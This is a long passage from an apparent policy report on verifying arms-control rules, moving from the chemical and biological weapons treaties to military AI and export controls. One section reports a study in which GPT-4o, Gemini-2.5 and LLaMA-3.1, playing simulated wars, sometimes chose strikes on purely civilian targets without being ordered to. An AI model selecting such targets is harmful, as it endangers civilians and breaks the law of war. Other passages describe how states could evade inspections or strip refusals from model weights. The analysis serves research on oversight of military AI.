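After Yeltsin's admission, governments tried to add inspections to the treaty. Negotiators worked on a legally binding protocol from 1995, and by 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. Under the draft, countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, and a new organisation modelled on the OPCW would have visited some of them at random. It could also have investigated suspected breaches.

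On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the other negotiators that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He said it would not make cheating easier to detect, and that visits could expose secrets of American biodefence and of drug companies. He also thought the draft could weaken existing export controls, such as those of the Australia Group, a club of supplier states. The talks collapsed, and that December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate.

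The first American reason was serious. A factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can grow anthrax in the same tanks, and a weapons maker can start from a single vial and sterilise the equipment before inspectors arrive. Random visits to declared sites would probably have missed a programme like the Soviet one.

But inspectors had recently shown that they could find a biological programme if they had enough power. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave UN inspectors sweeping access to Iraq. They found that Iraq had imported many tonnes more growth medium, the broth in which bacteria multiply, than its hospitals could plausibly use. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. No government would accept such access unless it had lost a war, and the draft protocol offered much less. Supporters of the draft replied that even imperfect visits would have made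 cheating harder.

The secrecy argument also looked different after the New York Times revealed secret American biodefence projects in September 2001, including one that involved copying a Soviet germ bomblet. The government considered this work defensive and legal, but visits would have made it harder to keep secret.

Governments have been trying again since 2022, with less ambition. A working group is discussing seven topics, including compliance and verification, and wants to set up two new mechanisms, one to review developments in science and one to help members cooperate on peaceful uses of biology. It decides by consensus. On the second day of its August session, the chair announced that delegates had agreed on 90.6 per cent of the final report, according to Richard Guthrie's daily reports for CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

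That number overstates the progress of the talks, because all of the agreement is provisional and a delegation can drop it if the whole report fails. On the first day, some delegations had also refused to confirm paragraphs they had accepted in informal meetings. Iran and Russia have raised the most objections in recent sessions, but the United States also questioned references to "legally-binding" verification and wanted to delete a mention of the Tianjin guidelines for scientists, which the State Department had once supported.

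The session ended on 21 August with a procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that delegates had made progress on the scientific mechanism but were still far apart on exports of biological materials and equipment. Their last five days of talks are due to start on 7 December. The next review conference is in 2027, and the chair warned that measures not ready to begin then might have to wait until the one after that, in 2032.

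The chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, was also among the diplomats who proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons in November. After that effort fell short, he said, "Diplomats are very slow," according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

### Did stigma do more than inspection?

One explanation for both treaties is that most states don't want poison or disease as weapons because most people find them disgusting, and that inspectors only confirm a choice governments have already made. The disgust is older than the inspectors, since Lamberth and Scharre trace the modern bans back to ancient prohibitions on poison.

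The biological treaty seems to support this. In half a century without inspectors, hardly any state has faced a credible accusation of using germs in war. Guthrie calls this an underlying success and gives the treaty much of the credit. But germs are poor weapons for most purposes. They take days to act, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and they may infect the army that released them. States could have given them up for those reasons alone. Soviet leaders saw more military value in them and built an arsenal. The stigma didn't stop them, but it made them hide the programme, and it made exposure damaging once Pasechnik had talked.

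Gas is a better test, because it had a stigma long before it had inspectors. Germany and Britain both held large stocks in the Second World War and did not use them on the battlefield, but each feared that the other would retaliate with gas. The stigma restrained governments much less when the victim couldn't retaliate. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. Iraq used it against Iran for much of the 1980s, and in 1988 it killed thousands of Kurds with gas in Halabja. Other governments did little in response at the time.

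Neither stigma nor inspection prevented the use of gas in Syria, but inspection probably made it less deadly. Once Syria had handed over most of the ingredients for sarin, its forces relied mainly on chlorine, which kills far fewer people, and no later attack came close to the death toll in Ghouta. It is less clear how much inspectors contributed to the destruction of the two largest stockpiles, the American and the Russian. The US Congress had ordered the army in 1985 to destroy most of the American stockpile, much of which was already obsolete. Even so, both countries would have had less reason to finish destroying their weapons if they couldn't have checked each other's progress.

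So stigma probably did more to keep most states from wanting these weapons, while inspection mattered more for states that already had them. Stigma also depends on someone establishing the facts, because governments that break these bans nearly always deny it. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco describes the chemical ban as a taboo that monitoring institutions reinforce, which fits the record better than crediting stigma or inspection alone.

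### The two bans beside military AI

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | 193 states | 189 states | No state, by any treaty specific to AI |
| To what act? | Never to make, hold or use toxic chemicals as weapons | Never to make or hold germs or toxins without a peaceful reason | Mostly to keep "human judgment" or "control", which states interpret differently |
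| Who looks? | OPCW inspectors | Nobody; about half of members report on themselves | The armed force that uses the system |
| Who judges? | The members, by vote | The UN Security Council, subject to veto | Usually the same government |
| What follows? | Loss of rights, joint measures, referral to the UN | Whatever the Security Council agrees on, so far nothing | Nothing agreed in advance |
| Physical trace | Large: tonnes of chemicals, munitions, residues | Small: a vial is enough to start | Very small: software is easy to copy, change or delete |
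| Civilian use | Wide for ingredients, almost none for nerve agents | Wide for equipment and many germs | Wide for nearly everything |
| Military value | Limited against protected troops | Low and unpredictable | High and rising |
| Stigma | Strong | Very strong | Weak, except for machines that choose human targets |

Military AI is more like biological weapons than chemical ones in its physical traces and civilian uses, but armies want it far more than they ever wanted biological weapons. *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan et al., 2025) cites an American project that aims to cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

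A total ban on AI is therefore not achievable, and Lamberth and Scharre compare it to a nineteenth-century rule against industrialisation. The chemical treaty benefited from a simple rule, "no gas", and a narrow AI ban, for example on autonomous weapons that target people, could be almost as clear. It might also come early enough, because few armies yet depend on such weapons.

Project Ploughshares points out that states have usually banned a weapon only after seeing what it did in war. Its claim that extensive use of chemical and biological weapons in both world wars led to the treaties against them is too broad, since germ warfare was rare outside Japan's attacks on China. Photographs of gas victims helped create a stigma against chemical weapons, but a photograph of a bombed building doesn't show whether a person or a machine chose the target.

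Rules on military AI could also define what they ban by purpose. The same image-recognition software can sort fruit or find soldiers, so a rule against the software itself would restrict too many harmless uses. Inspectors can't see intentions, so under the chemical treaty they judge purpose from the types and amounts of chemicals. A tonne of sarin, for example, is far more than medical research needs. For AI, the equivalent evidence might be which targets a model can recognise and whether its output can fire a weapon without anyone's approval. A drone with software that detects people and releases a grenade would have no believable peaceful purpose.

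National criminal law could also help enforce limits on military AI, as it does for the chemical weapons ban. A chemist whose employer wants nerve gas for an illegal customer can point to a statute, while an AI engineer in a similar position has only a professional code. A treaty could require its members to criminalize building or selling forbidden autonomous weapons, which would give company managers a personal reason to ask what a customer wants. Such laws would do little about governments that break the rules themselves, since Soviet prosecutors, for example, were not going to charge the staff of Biopreparat.

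States could also set up a standing technical body, even if they never agreed on inspections. When the OPCW investigates an attack, it sends samples to at least two independent laboratories that it has approved in advance. A similar network could examine the computers from crashed drones, such as those at Zaporizhzhia, and publish what the software was set to attack, without needing access to anyone's bases. The OPCW keeps adding to such expertise. Britain supports a plan for a new network of laboratories to identify biological toxins, according to the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, from October 2026. Members of the biological treaty, by contrast, have spent four years discussing a mechanism for scientific advice and still don't have one, partly because any member can block it.

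Counting and destroying stocks would not work for AI. Inspectors could watch the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemicals, but a state could delete a model in front of them and keep a copy elsewhere. Lists of banned items would also be less useful. A nerve agent's chemistry stays the same after the OPCW's members list it, but a list of forbidden models would be out of date within months. Routine factory visits would be harder still, since a civilian drone plant may differ from a military one only in the software it installs.

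## How compliance with rules on military AI could be checked

Inspectors can't check compliance with a rule that a person must choose every target by counting or photographing armed drones, because only the software determines whether a drone attacks under remote control or on its own (Altmann, 2024, *Verification Is Possible*). In some weapons the difference may be just a setting (Kallenborn, 2025, *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*).

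An inspector could ask to read a drone's software. Altmann, a physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, expects armed forces to refuse because they would find this far too intrusive. Even if they agreed, they could change the software after the inspection, so he concludes that it is virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone can't attack by itself.

A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, because bomb bays, guns and mounting points under the wings are visible. But about 40 countries already had armed drones when Altmann wrote, and he didn't expect those countries to give them up soon.

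Doubts about verification can keep a state out of a treaty. In 1999 the US Senate rejected a ban on nuclear tests partly because senators disagreed about whether anyone could detect cheating. Altmann adds that governments have sometimes used such doubts as a pretext for rejecting limits they didn't want.

### What openness costs a state

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes a trade-off between transparency and security. A state must reveal enough to prove that it is keeping an agreement, but the same information may show a rival the state's weaknesses. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons also learns its layout, which would help her own air force bomb it.

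In one model, a state can arm in secret while a rival watches for signs of it. Let λ be the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ the chance that the rival detects an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. The rival always notices successful arming, so the chance that it discovers cheating in a given round is λ + τ(1 − λ).

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 10 per cent and that satellites and spies give the rival a τ of 20 per cent. The chance of exposure is then 28 per cent, but it rises to 82 per cent if inspectors raise τ to 80 per cent. An agreement lasts only if this chance, multiplied by what the cheat would lose if the agreement collapsed, at least equals what it expects to gain by cheating.

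Inspections make cheating more likely to be exposed, but they can also improve the rival's chances in a war. If inspections open enough to deter a state from cheating would also make it too vulnerable, there would be no agreement.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement of the time covered only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor without the other's help. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors because it thought the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. This explanation fits the later years better than the early 1990s, when Iraq was hiding a biological weapons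 programme.

The trade-off is probably severe for military AI. An inspector who learned which shapes a drone's software detects could tell her own army how to disguise its vehicles. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that agreements are hardest to design when a technology's military and civilian versions look alike and a country uses it throughout its economy and armed forces. Inspectors then have to look closely to find a breach, and in doing so they see much that is unrelated to it.

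In the model, a rival may miss cheating but never mistakes compliance for cheating. That assumption is unrealistic for AI. A drone with a camera and an AI chip may look autonomous even though an operator picks every target, so a rival could wrongly accuse a state of breaking the rule.

Rivals sometimes accept close monitoring. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political change inside a country, such as a new leader, can make an agreement possible. States that had expected the other side to cheat may then take a calculated risk on a deal with intensive inspections.

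### What each check can show

No single check solves the problem, but some give away much less than others.

| Check | Does it exist today? | What it can show | What it may reveal to a rival | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policies and legal reviews | Some policies; most reviews are secret | Who must approve a weapon, and by what standard | Little | Whether anyone follows the policy |
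| Witnessed tests | Yes, within armed forces; a proposal between rivals | How one version behaves in set conditions | Performance and weak points | Other versions, settings and conditions |
| Sealed engagement records | Recordings exist; sealing them for inspectors is a proposal | Whether a person ordered a past attack | Tactics, after a delay | Staged or missing recordings |
| Digital fingerprints | Yes, in ordinary computing; a proposal for arms control | Whether software has changed | Almost nothing | What the software does |
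| Measuring computing power | Rough estimates from outside; treaty limits are a proposal | Very large data centres and training runs | Where a country's computing is and how much it has | Small models that run on a drone |
| Site visits | Yes, for other weapons; a proposal for AI | Hardware, control stations and staff | The layout and readiness of a base | Updates after the visit |
| Intelligence and wreckage | Yes | What a particular weapon could do | Whatever survives, with or without consent | Encrypted or destroyed software |

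The easiest check is to read a government's published policies. For example, a foreign government can learn from Directive 3000.09 which American officials must approve an autonomous weapon. Kallenborn considers such documents useful context for judging whether an accusation is plausible, since an army that plans to use autonomous weapons also has to write doctrine and train people for them. But a government can publish a strict policy and secretly waive it.

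Reviews would be more informative if governments exchanged them. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* explains that US weapons-review policy focuses on whether a system can be shown to behave predictably, which depends more on its software than on its airframe. A useful summary of a review would therefore state which software version the lawyers reviewed and what evidence they had, but it could leave out the test scores that an enemy would most want.

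At a witnessed test, foreign observers could set up dummy soldiers, lorries and tanks and see which ones a drone attacks. This would be good evidence of how that drone behaved on that day with those settings. The host would want an easy test, partly to hide the drone's weaknesses, but the observers would learn most from a hard one.

States that buy AI-enabled weapons may be able to demand tests of them sooner than rival states can. The Future Society, a policy organisation, writes that importing states often can't independently verify the functions that shape targeting, and that existing rules on arms transfers don't require anyone to do so. It proposes that African states put enforceable conditions in their purchase contracts and share regional facilities to test whether weapons meet them. A seller that refused could lose the order, and the buyers wouldn't have to wait for a treaty. The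 plan depends on buyers having more than one willing seller, which a country at war may not have.

### A test of language models in simulated wars

Software that recommends targets is easier to test than a drone because researchers can run it through hundreds of simulated crises. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested three large language models this way: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1.

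In each simulation, the same model played all six fictional countries in an air war. In each of 14 turns, every country chose three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from sending messages to bombing a refugee camp. Another prompt was used to summarise the results for the next turn. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, with ten set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

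All three models sometimes attacked purely civilian targets, which Drinkall counts as breaches of the principle of distinction.

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation | Average strikes on dual-use targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

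Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, serve both civilians and armies, so attacking them can be legal. The models did not differ significantly in how often they attacked these targets. For the number of civilian strikes, only the gap between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically significant. The region made little difference to civilian strikes.

Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of deaths, taken from a few historical attacks. The average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Asking a model a single question would not have revealed this increase. Other researchers have tested whether models refuse openly illegal orders, but a model could pass such a test and still choose a hospital from a list of targets ten turns into a crisis.

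These rates depend heavily on the set-up. Half of the 30 available actions were strikes, which Drinkall concedes may have encouraged aggression. Each simulation involved 252 choices (six countries making three choices in each of 14 turns), so LLaMA's 3.47 civilian strikes were about 1.4 per cent of its choices. That rate would still be alarming in a real headquarters, but it sounds very different from "two-thirds". The experiment also had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether officers given the same options would have done better.

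The experiment shows that these versions could choose an unlawful strike without an order to. This is a good reason to test any related model before using it to plan attacks. The experiment doesn't measure the error rate of a fielded system, which may have different training, filters, instructions and data, and an officer who can reject its suggestions. Drinkall doesn't claim to predict how such systems behave. All three models are also well behind today's best.

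Tests are better at identifying models that break the rules than at confirming that a model follows them. If a model completed 30 simulations without a civilian strike, the true share of simulations with such a strike could still be nearly 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. More runs would narrow the range, but only for crises that resemble those tested. A supplier that knew the scenarios could also train its model to pass them.

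### Sealing the record of an attack

In 2013, Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed a way around the software problem. Inspectors would check after an attack whether a person had controlled it, instead of asking what the drone could do. The scheme relies on a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code.

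The scheme would work like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and who was responsible.
2. The drone separately records when it fired.
3. Both compute hashes of their records and store them with the time.
4. Inspectors collect the hashes regularly, while the army keeps the recordings.
5. Months later, inspectors ask for the recordings of selected attacks and recompute the hashes. If the codes match, nobody has altered the recordings since.

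This eases much of the transparency trade-off, because the hashes reveal nothing about tactics and the recordings are shared only once they are no longer militarily useful. Altmann thinks the delay would rarely need to be much longer than a year. Armed forces already routinely record remote attacks, so he expects the extra cost to be negligible. Inspectors could choose which attacks to check at random or because something looked suspicious, such as a reaction too fast for a person.

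A matching hash doesn't prove that the recording shows what really happened. An army controls its own cameras and clocks, so it could film an operator pressing a button that did nothing, or omit some attacks. A treaty could discourage omissions by treating a missing record as a breach, so that wreckage or a witness would be enough to put the burden of proof on the attacker. Altmann accepts that researchers still need to study cheating systematically, and the scheme still needs development and testing.

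Jamming is another difficulty. In the basic scheme, the control station sends its code to the drone right after the attack to prove that the two had a working link, but drones with last-mile autonomy have often lost that link by then. Drones that destroy themselves in the attack already need a different procedure, and its designers would have to decide whether a choice made before the link failed counts as human control.

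Governments could start using sealed records before agreeing on a treaty. Altmann suggests a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes as a confidence-building measure. The same method would work for decision-support software. If the Department of Defense deposited hashes of the target-selection records that the Senate committee's draft would require, investigators could tell whether anyone had changed a record after a strike like the one on Minab.

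Inspectors could also use hashes as digital fingerprints to check whether a drone's software has changed. They would compute the hash of the approved version and, months later, compare it with the hash of the software on the drone. Phones already use a similar check to reject altered software. Nuclear inspectors put numbered, tamper-evident seals on containers for a similar purpose.

A software fingerprint would help inspectors check that soldiers are using the version of a weapon that passed legal review. It can't show what the software does, so somebody has to test that version first. The inspectors must also trust the machine that computes the fingerprint, because a rigged drone could report the approved code while running another program. Armies also update drones so often that most fingerprint changes would come from routine updates. The check would work best on the part of the software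 that authorises an attack, if engineers can keep it separate from the parts that change every few weeks.

### Measuring computing power

Much of the research on verifying AI agreements is about how to stop a country from secretly training a very powerful model, not about checking compliance with rules on military AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres, and sorts them by how much cooperation each method needs.

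- *No permission from the suspected state:* satellite and heat images, whistleblowers, measurements of energy use, customs data and financial records.
- *Permission for inspectors:* visits to data centres, chip factories and AI developers.
- *Agreement on chip design:* chips that report their location, which could also help with export controls, and chips that report forbidden uses.

Computing power is attractive to inspectors because it is physical. A training run for one of the most powerful models of 2024 took about 10^25 calculations, which requires thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity, and cooling that a satellite may detect. Inspectors can estimate how many calculations a site has done from how much electricity it uses. Wasil and colleagues warn that these estimates are coarse and may reveal only large violations.

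The methods aren't equally ready. Governments already use satellites and customs data to check compliance with other agreements. Chips that report on their users would need more research, and older chips without the feature are already in use. The survey's closest precedent for such chips is a line of Nvidia graphics cards that slowed down when they detected that customers were using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners found ways around the restriction, and a state would have more engineers to work on doing the same.

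Wasil and colleagues drew up their list of methods from the literature and informal interviews. They don't claim it is comprehensive, and they haven't tested the methods against a determined opponent. They suggest combining methods so that one covers the gaps in another. A later overview, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), says research in the field is still at an early stage.

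None of this would help much with drones. The drones at Zaporizhzhia ran on a cheap minicomputer, and an army can train software to recognise tanks without a large data centre. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, adds that hardware controls are probably insufficient to prevent misuse, partly because algorithms are improving and users can adapt freely available models. Limits on computing would suit an agreement on the most powerful general models, some of which armed forces use for planning. Even then, the size of a data centre wouldn't show whether it was being used to select targets or to answer emails.

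Cryptography might eventually let inspectors learn more without seeing secrets. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A developer might use one to prove that it ran an approved model. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that earlier versions of the technique for AI don't hide the model's architecture, which companies often treat as highly sensitive.

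### Site visits and the odds of finding a breach

Inspectors at a military base can't rule out autonomous software, but they can check whether the army's account is plausible. If an army says that people control all its drones, it should have enough control stations and trained operators to fly them. Altmann recommends combining base visits with observation of manoeuvres, where a large swarm with only a few operators would be suspicious. European states already have a model for this in the Vienna Document, an agreement on exchanging military information and observing exercises.

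Visits also depend on relations between the states. New START allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year each. Russia halted them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following year. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that both countries promised to keep to the warhead limits anyway, but it had become harder to confirm that they did.

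The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, recommends focusing on how deeply inspectors may look and which events trigger an inspection. Agreeing on triggers in advance matters for AI because governments will otherwise argue about whether a strange attack justifies an inspection. For example, a treaty could require an inspection after an attack by a drone that had no working control link.

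Inspectors could rarely examine every weapon, so they would take a sample, which might miss breaches. In a hypothetical army with 200 drones, 10 contain forbidden software. If inspectors examine 20 drones at random and recognise every breach they see, they have a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10.

Breaches are hard to recognise in software. If the inspectors notice a forbidden program only half the time, their chance of finding at least one falls to about 40 per cent. Better tools would help as much as more inspections. Even if the inspectors recognised every forbidden program on the drones they examined, they would have to examine 40 drones instead of 20 for a 90 per cent chance of finding one.

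In a real fleet, an army often sends the same update to every drone of a type, so one careful inspection could expose all of them. But the night before the visit, the army could also send them all a version that follows the rule, and then no sample would be large enough to reveal the violation. Sampling is more reliable for sealed engagement records, because an army can't change last month's hashes once inspectors have them. As with the drones, if 10 of 200 recorded attacks broke the rule, checking 20 would give a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one.

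### Intelligence and battlefield wreckage

Wreckage is the best evidence available without the attacker's cooperation. Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million drones and lose huge numbers of them. Kallenborn describes how investigators can recover flight logs, images and video from wrecked drones and trace components to their makers.

If a drone had no way to receive commands, Kallenborn considers that strong evidence that it operated autonomously. Investigators have to look for a fibre-optic cable as well as an antenna, because some drones in Ukraine receive commands by cable. The lack of a specialised AI chip is strong evidence that a drone did not operate autonomously. The presence of one is only weak evidence of autonomy, since the chip may just have helped a drone flown by an operator stay locked on its target.

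Investigators could also look at how drones behave in flight. If a drone reacts faster than a person could, or hundreds of drones adapt together to events, a person is probably not controlling each attack. But drones on preset routes can also arrive in large numbers, so investigators would need to see a group change course in response to events.

The best-known accusation is hard to settle because there isn't enough evidence. In March 2021 a UN report said that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that the drones had been used this way but acknowledged that Turkish systems could have the technology. Investigators at Zaporizhzhia, by contrast, had the hardware and could read the code.

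Manufacturers can make such work much harder by encrypting the software or adding a self-destruct device. Kallenborn therefore wants governments and other organisations to invest in drone forensics before they need it. He doesn't expect investigations after the fact to deter every use of autonomous weapons, but thinks they could deter the worst uses.

Spies and insiders can uncover evidence that can't be found in wreckage, such as an order to switch on autonomous targeting. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work, and international inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. Inspectors are often more useful when someone has told them where to look. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying insiders for verified information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The Commission paid three whistleblowers $83 million in one case about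 a bank's misuse of customers' funds.

A government can share wreckage more easily than intelligence, which it may withhold because showing it could expose the source. Other states then have to take the government's word.

### Which rules outsiders could check

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be the easiest of the main proposals to check, because one recovered drone with readable software could prove a breach. Investigators would have to find an instruction to attack when the drone detects a person. The ability to detect people would not be enough evidence, because a drone may recognise people in order to avoid them.

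Lamberth and Scharre find that armies have generally obeyed complete bans in wartime better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions work without formal inspections, although member states must report on destroying their stocks. An exception for defensive systems wouldn't necessarily undermine a ban on targeting people. A working paper from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018) would allow automatic defence only when people can't react in time, and never against people. It argues that such narrow exceptions wouldn't be particularly difficult to verify.

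A government's own auditors can easily check compliance with a duty to test a weapon by asking for the test report. Sometimes they find that there isn't one, as happened with the AI systems at the US tax service. Foreign governments would need access to the report and a digital fingerprint linking it to the software in use. They would also have to judge whether the tests were hard enough, because a state could comply fully with a badly written duty by running an easy test.

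A duty to keep human judgment is harder still to check, because even sealed records couldn't show what an officer thought. The records would be more useful if the rule set a minimum, such as the second source that the House bill from July would require for AI-generated targets. Inspectors could then find a breach without deciding how much judgment was "appropriate".

A ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions is nearly impossible to verify. The systems that carry launch orders are among a state's most secret, and an inspector who understood them well enough to rule out AI might also learn how to disable them. In peacetime there would be no wreckage to examine, and an investigation after a launch would come too late. Wasil and colleagues leave the use of AI in nuclear systems to future research.

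AI is also likely to inform decisions about using nuclear weapons, even if it never makes them. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American strategy for linking sensors and commanders across the armed forces, in which AI helps to organise and analyse incoming information. The strategy also aims to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. Governments could describe their procedures to each other, or show how an officer checks a warning against a source that doesn't use AI. This would make a promise to leave the decision to humans more believable, but it wouldn't prove that a government had no other, undisclosed system.

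### Showing restraint without inspectors

A state that can't prove it is keeping a promise may still be able to ensure that breaking it would hurt its own interests. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this idea to a more extreme problem than battlefield rules, which is how the United States could reassure rivals that it wouldn't use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. Without such reassurance, a rival might attack first to prevent the lead.

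A public promise is the simplest commitment a government can make, and breaking it would damage the government's reputation. But a state with an overwhelming advantage might no longer care what others thought of it, and even a sincere promise might not survive a change of president. Spending money to look peaceful is no more reliable, since an aggressive government would do the same if that kept rivals quiet until it was ready to act. Patell and Guest think it is more promising for a state to take on costs that it could recover by behaving well. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word.

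Another proposal is to build AI that lacks dangerous abilities or reliably refuses to use them. Rivals would have to believe that every American system they knew about was built this way, and that there were no secret ones. The first claim is hard to check because anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals. Checking the second might require tracking much of the computing power in the United States. Developers also don't yet know how to make refusals fully reliable.

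Patell and Guest don't think any of the near-term measures would be enough alone. They are more hopeful where rivals are unsure how large the American lead will be or what the United States would do with it, because a modest increase in confidence might then prevent an attack. The chip arrangement is much more speculative, and they think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like it today.

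Some of their milder suggestions would suit ordinary rules on military AI. One is to amend Directive 3000.09 as a public signal of restraint, although they warn that rivals might take a change as a sign that the United States had developed new capabilities. Battlefield rules are a less demanding case because no army would gain world dominance by breaking a rule on drones, so damage to its reputation would weigh more heavily. The update to the directive that Trump ordered in June will be an early public signal. If it drops the requirement for human judgment, other governments will be able to see that without inspectors.

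## Export controls

A government that controls the export of weapons and chips can demand promises from foreign buyers before delivery and refuse to supply them again if they break those promises. This doesn't require a treaty, because the large arms-producing countries already have offices that license exports.

### How a licence works

Suppose a company wants to sell a foreign army drones that can hold a target after jamming has cut the radio link. In most supplier countries the sale goes through six steps:

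1. *Control list:* The company checks whether the government lists the product, usually by technical features such as range. Many governments can also require a licence for an unlisted product if they suspect a dangerous use.
2. *Application:* The company tells the licensing office what it wants to sell, to whom and for what purpose.
3. *End-user statement:* The buyer promises to use the drones only for that purpose and not to pass them on without permission.
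4. *Conditions:* Officials refuse the sale or approve it, often with limits on quantity or use.
5. *Check after delivery:* Officials may visit the buyer to see whether the drones are where they should be.
6. *Penalty:* Courts can punish the exporter, and the government can cut off the buyer.

Exporters risk up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation of American export controls. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Suppliers can also put pressure on a foreign army by withholding spare parts and software updates.

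Checks after delivery are usually the weakest step. In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, had about a dozen officers abroad to do these checks. One of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

The officers also need the host government's permission. Before October 2022, China often delayed their visits. That month, BIS announced that it would put a company on a watch list if its government held up a check for 60 days, and on a blacklist after another 60. The threat of losing American goods gave inspectors access that no treaty provided, and by August 2023 BIS had removed 27 Chinese companies from the watch list after successful checks.

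### A code of conduct as a condition of sale

The United States has already tried this with drones. From February 2015, foreign buyers of American military drones had to accept principles for their use, which required them to follow international law, not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or unlawful force against their own people, and to train operators to avoid unintended harm. But the US turned down or delayed some requests, and Iraq, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates bought armed drones from China. The first Trump administration loosened the export policy in 2018 and 2020, partly to win customers back.

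Canada enforced a condition of this kind against an ally. In 2020 it suspended exports of targeting cameras to Turkey while it investigated their use on Turkish drones in Azerbaijan's war with Armenia. It concluded that this use broke Turkey's assurances and cancelled the permits in April 2021. Turkey switched to a camera made by a Turkish company. Canada reopened exports in 2024, after Turkey approved Sweden's entry into NATO, as part of a bargain that was not about how the cameras had been used.

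A condition that the buyer use an AI weapon "responsibly" would be as hard to check as a general duty of human judgment. The seller could require more specific acts, such as keeping sealed records of attacks, leaving a block on targeting people in place, and letting technicians check the software's digital fingerprint during maintenance. The buyer would reveal less to the seller than to a rival's inspector, because the seller already knows how the weapon works.

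The seller's government could also review the weapon's legality before export. Reinhold and colleagues report an argument that states that are party to Additional Protocol I must do this even when a private company makes the weapon for a foreign customer.

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, already requires its roughly 115 parties to assess the risks of an arms export before they approve it. They must refuse if they know the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Otherwise, they must consider whether the buyer could use the arms for serious violations of the law of war or human rights, and whether safeguards could reduce that risk. If an "overriding" risk remains, they must refuse. China is a party, but Russia never signed, and the United States signed but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify.

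The Arms Trade Treaty covers tanks, combat aircraft, missiles and other conventional arms, but targeting software sold on its own doesn't fit easily into any of its categories. The risk assessment it requires mostly concerns the buyer's intentions and record. For an AI weapon, the assessment should also cover how often the software misidentifies targets in the buyer's terrain.

The treaty has no body that can overrule an exporter, but national courts sometimes hear cases about exports. In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter jet parts to Israel, because of a clear risk that Israel would use the jets in serious violations of the law of war. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the appeals court should have left that assessment to the government, and told the government to reassess the licence.

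### The supplier groups

Buyers can avoid one supplier's conditions by going to another, so supplier states have formed groups that agree on common control lists.

| | Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) | Australia Group (1985) | Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 42 states, including Russia but not China | 42 states and the EU, without Russia or China | 35 states, including Russia but not China |
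| Main subject | Conventional arms and dual-use technology | Ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | Missiles and drones that could carry weapons of mass destruction |
| Drones | Military drones, and civilian ones that can fly for an hour beyond the operator's sight | Spraying equipment for drones | Drones with a range of 300 km; strictest if they also carry 500 kg |
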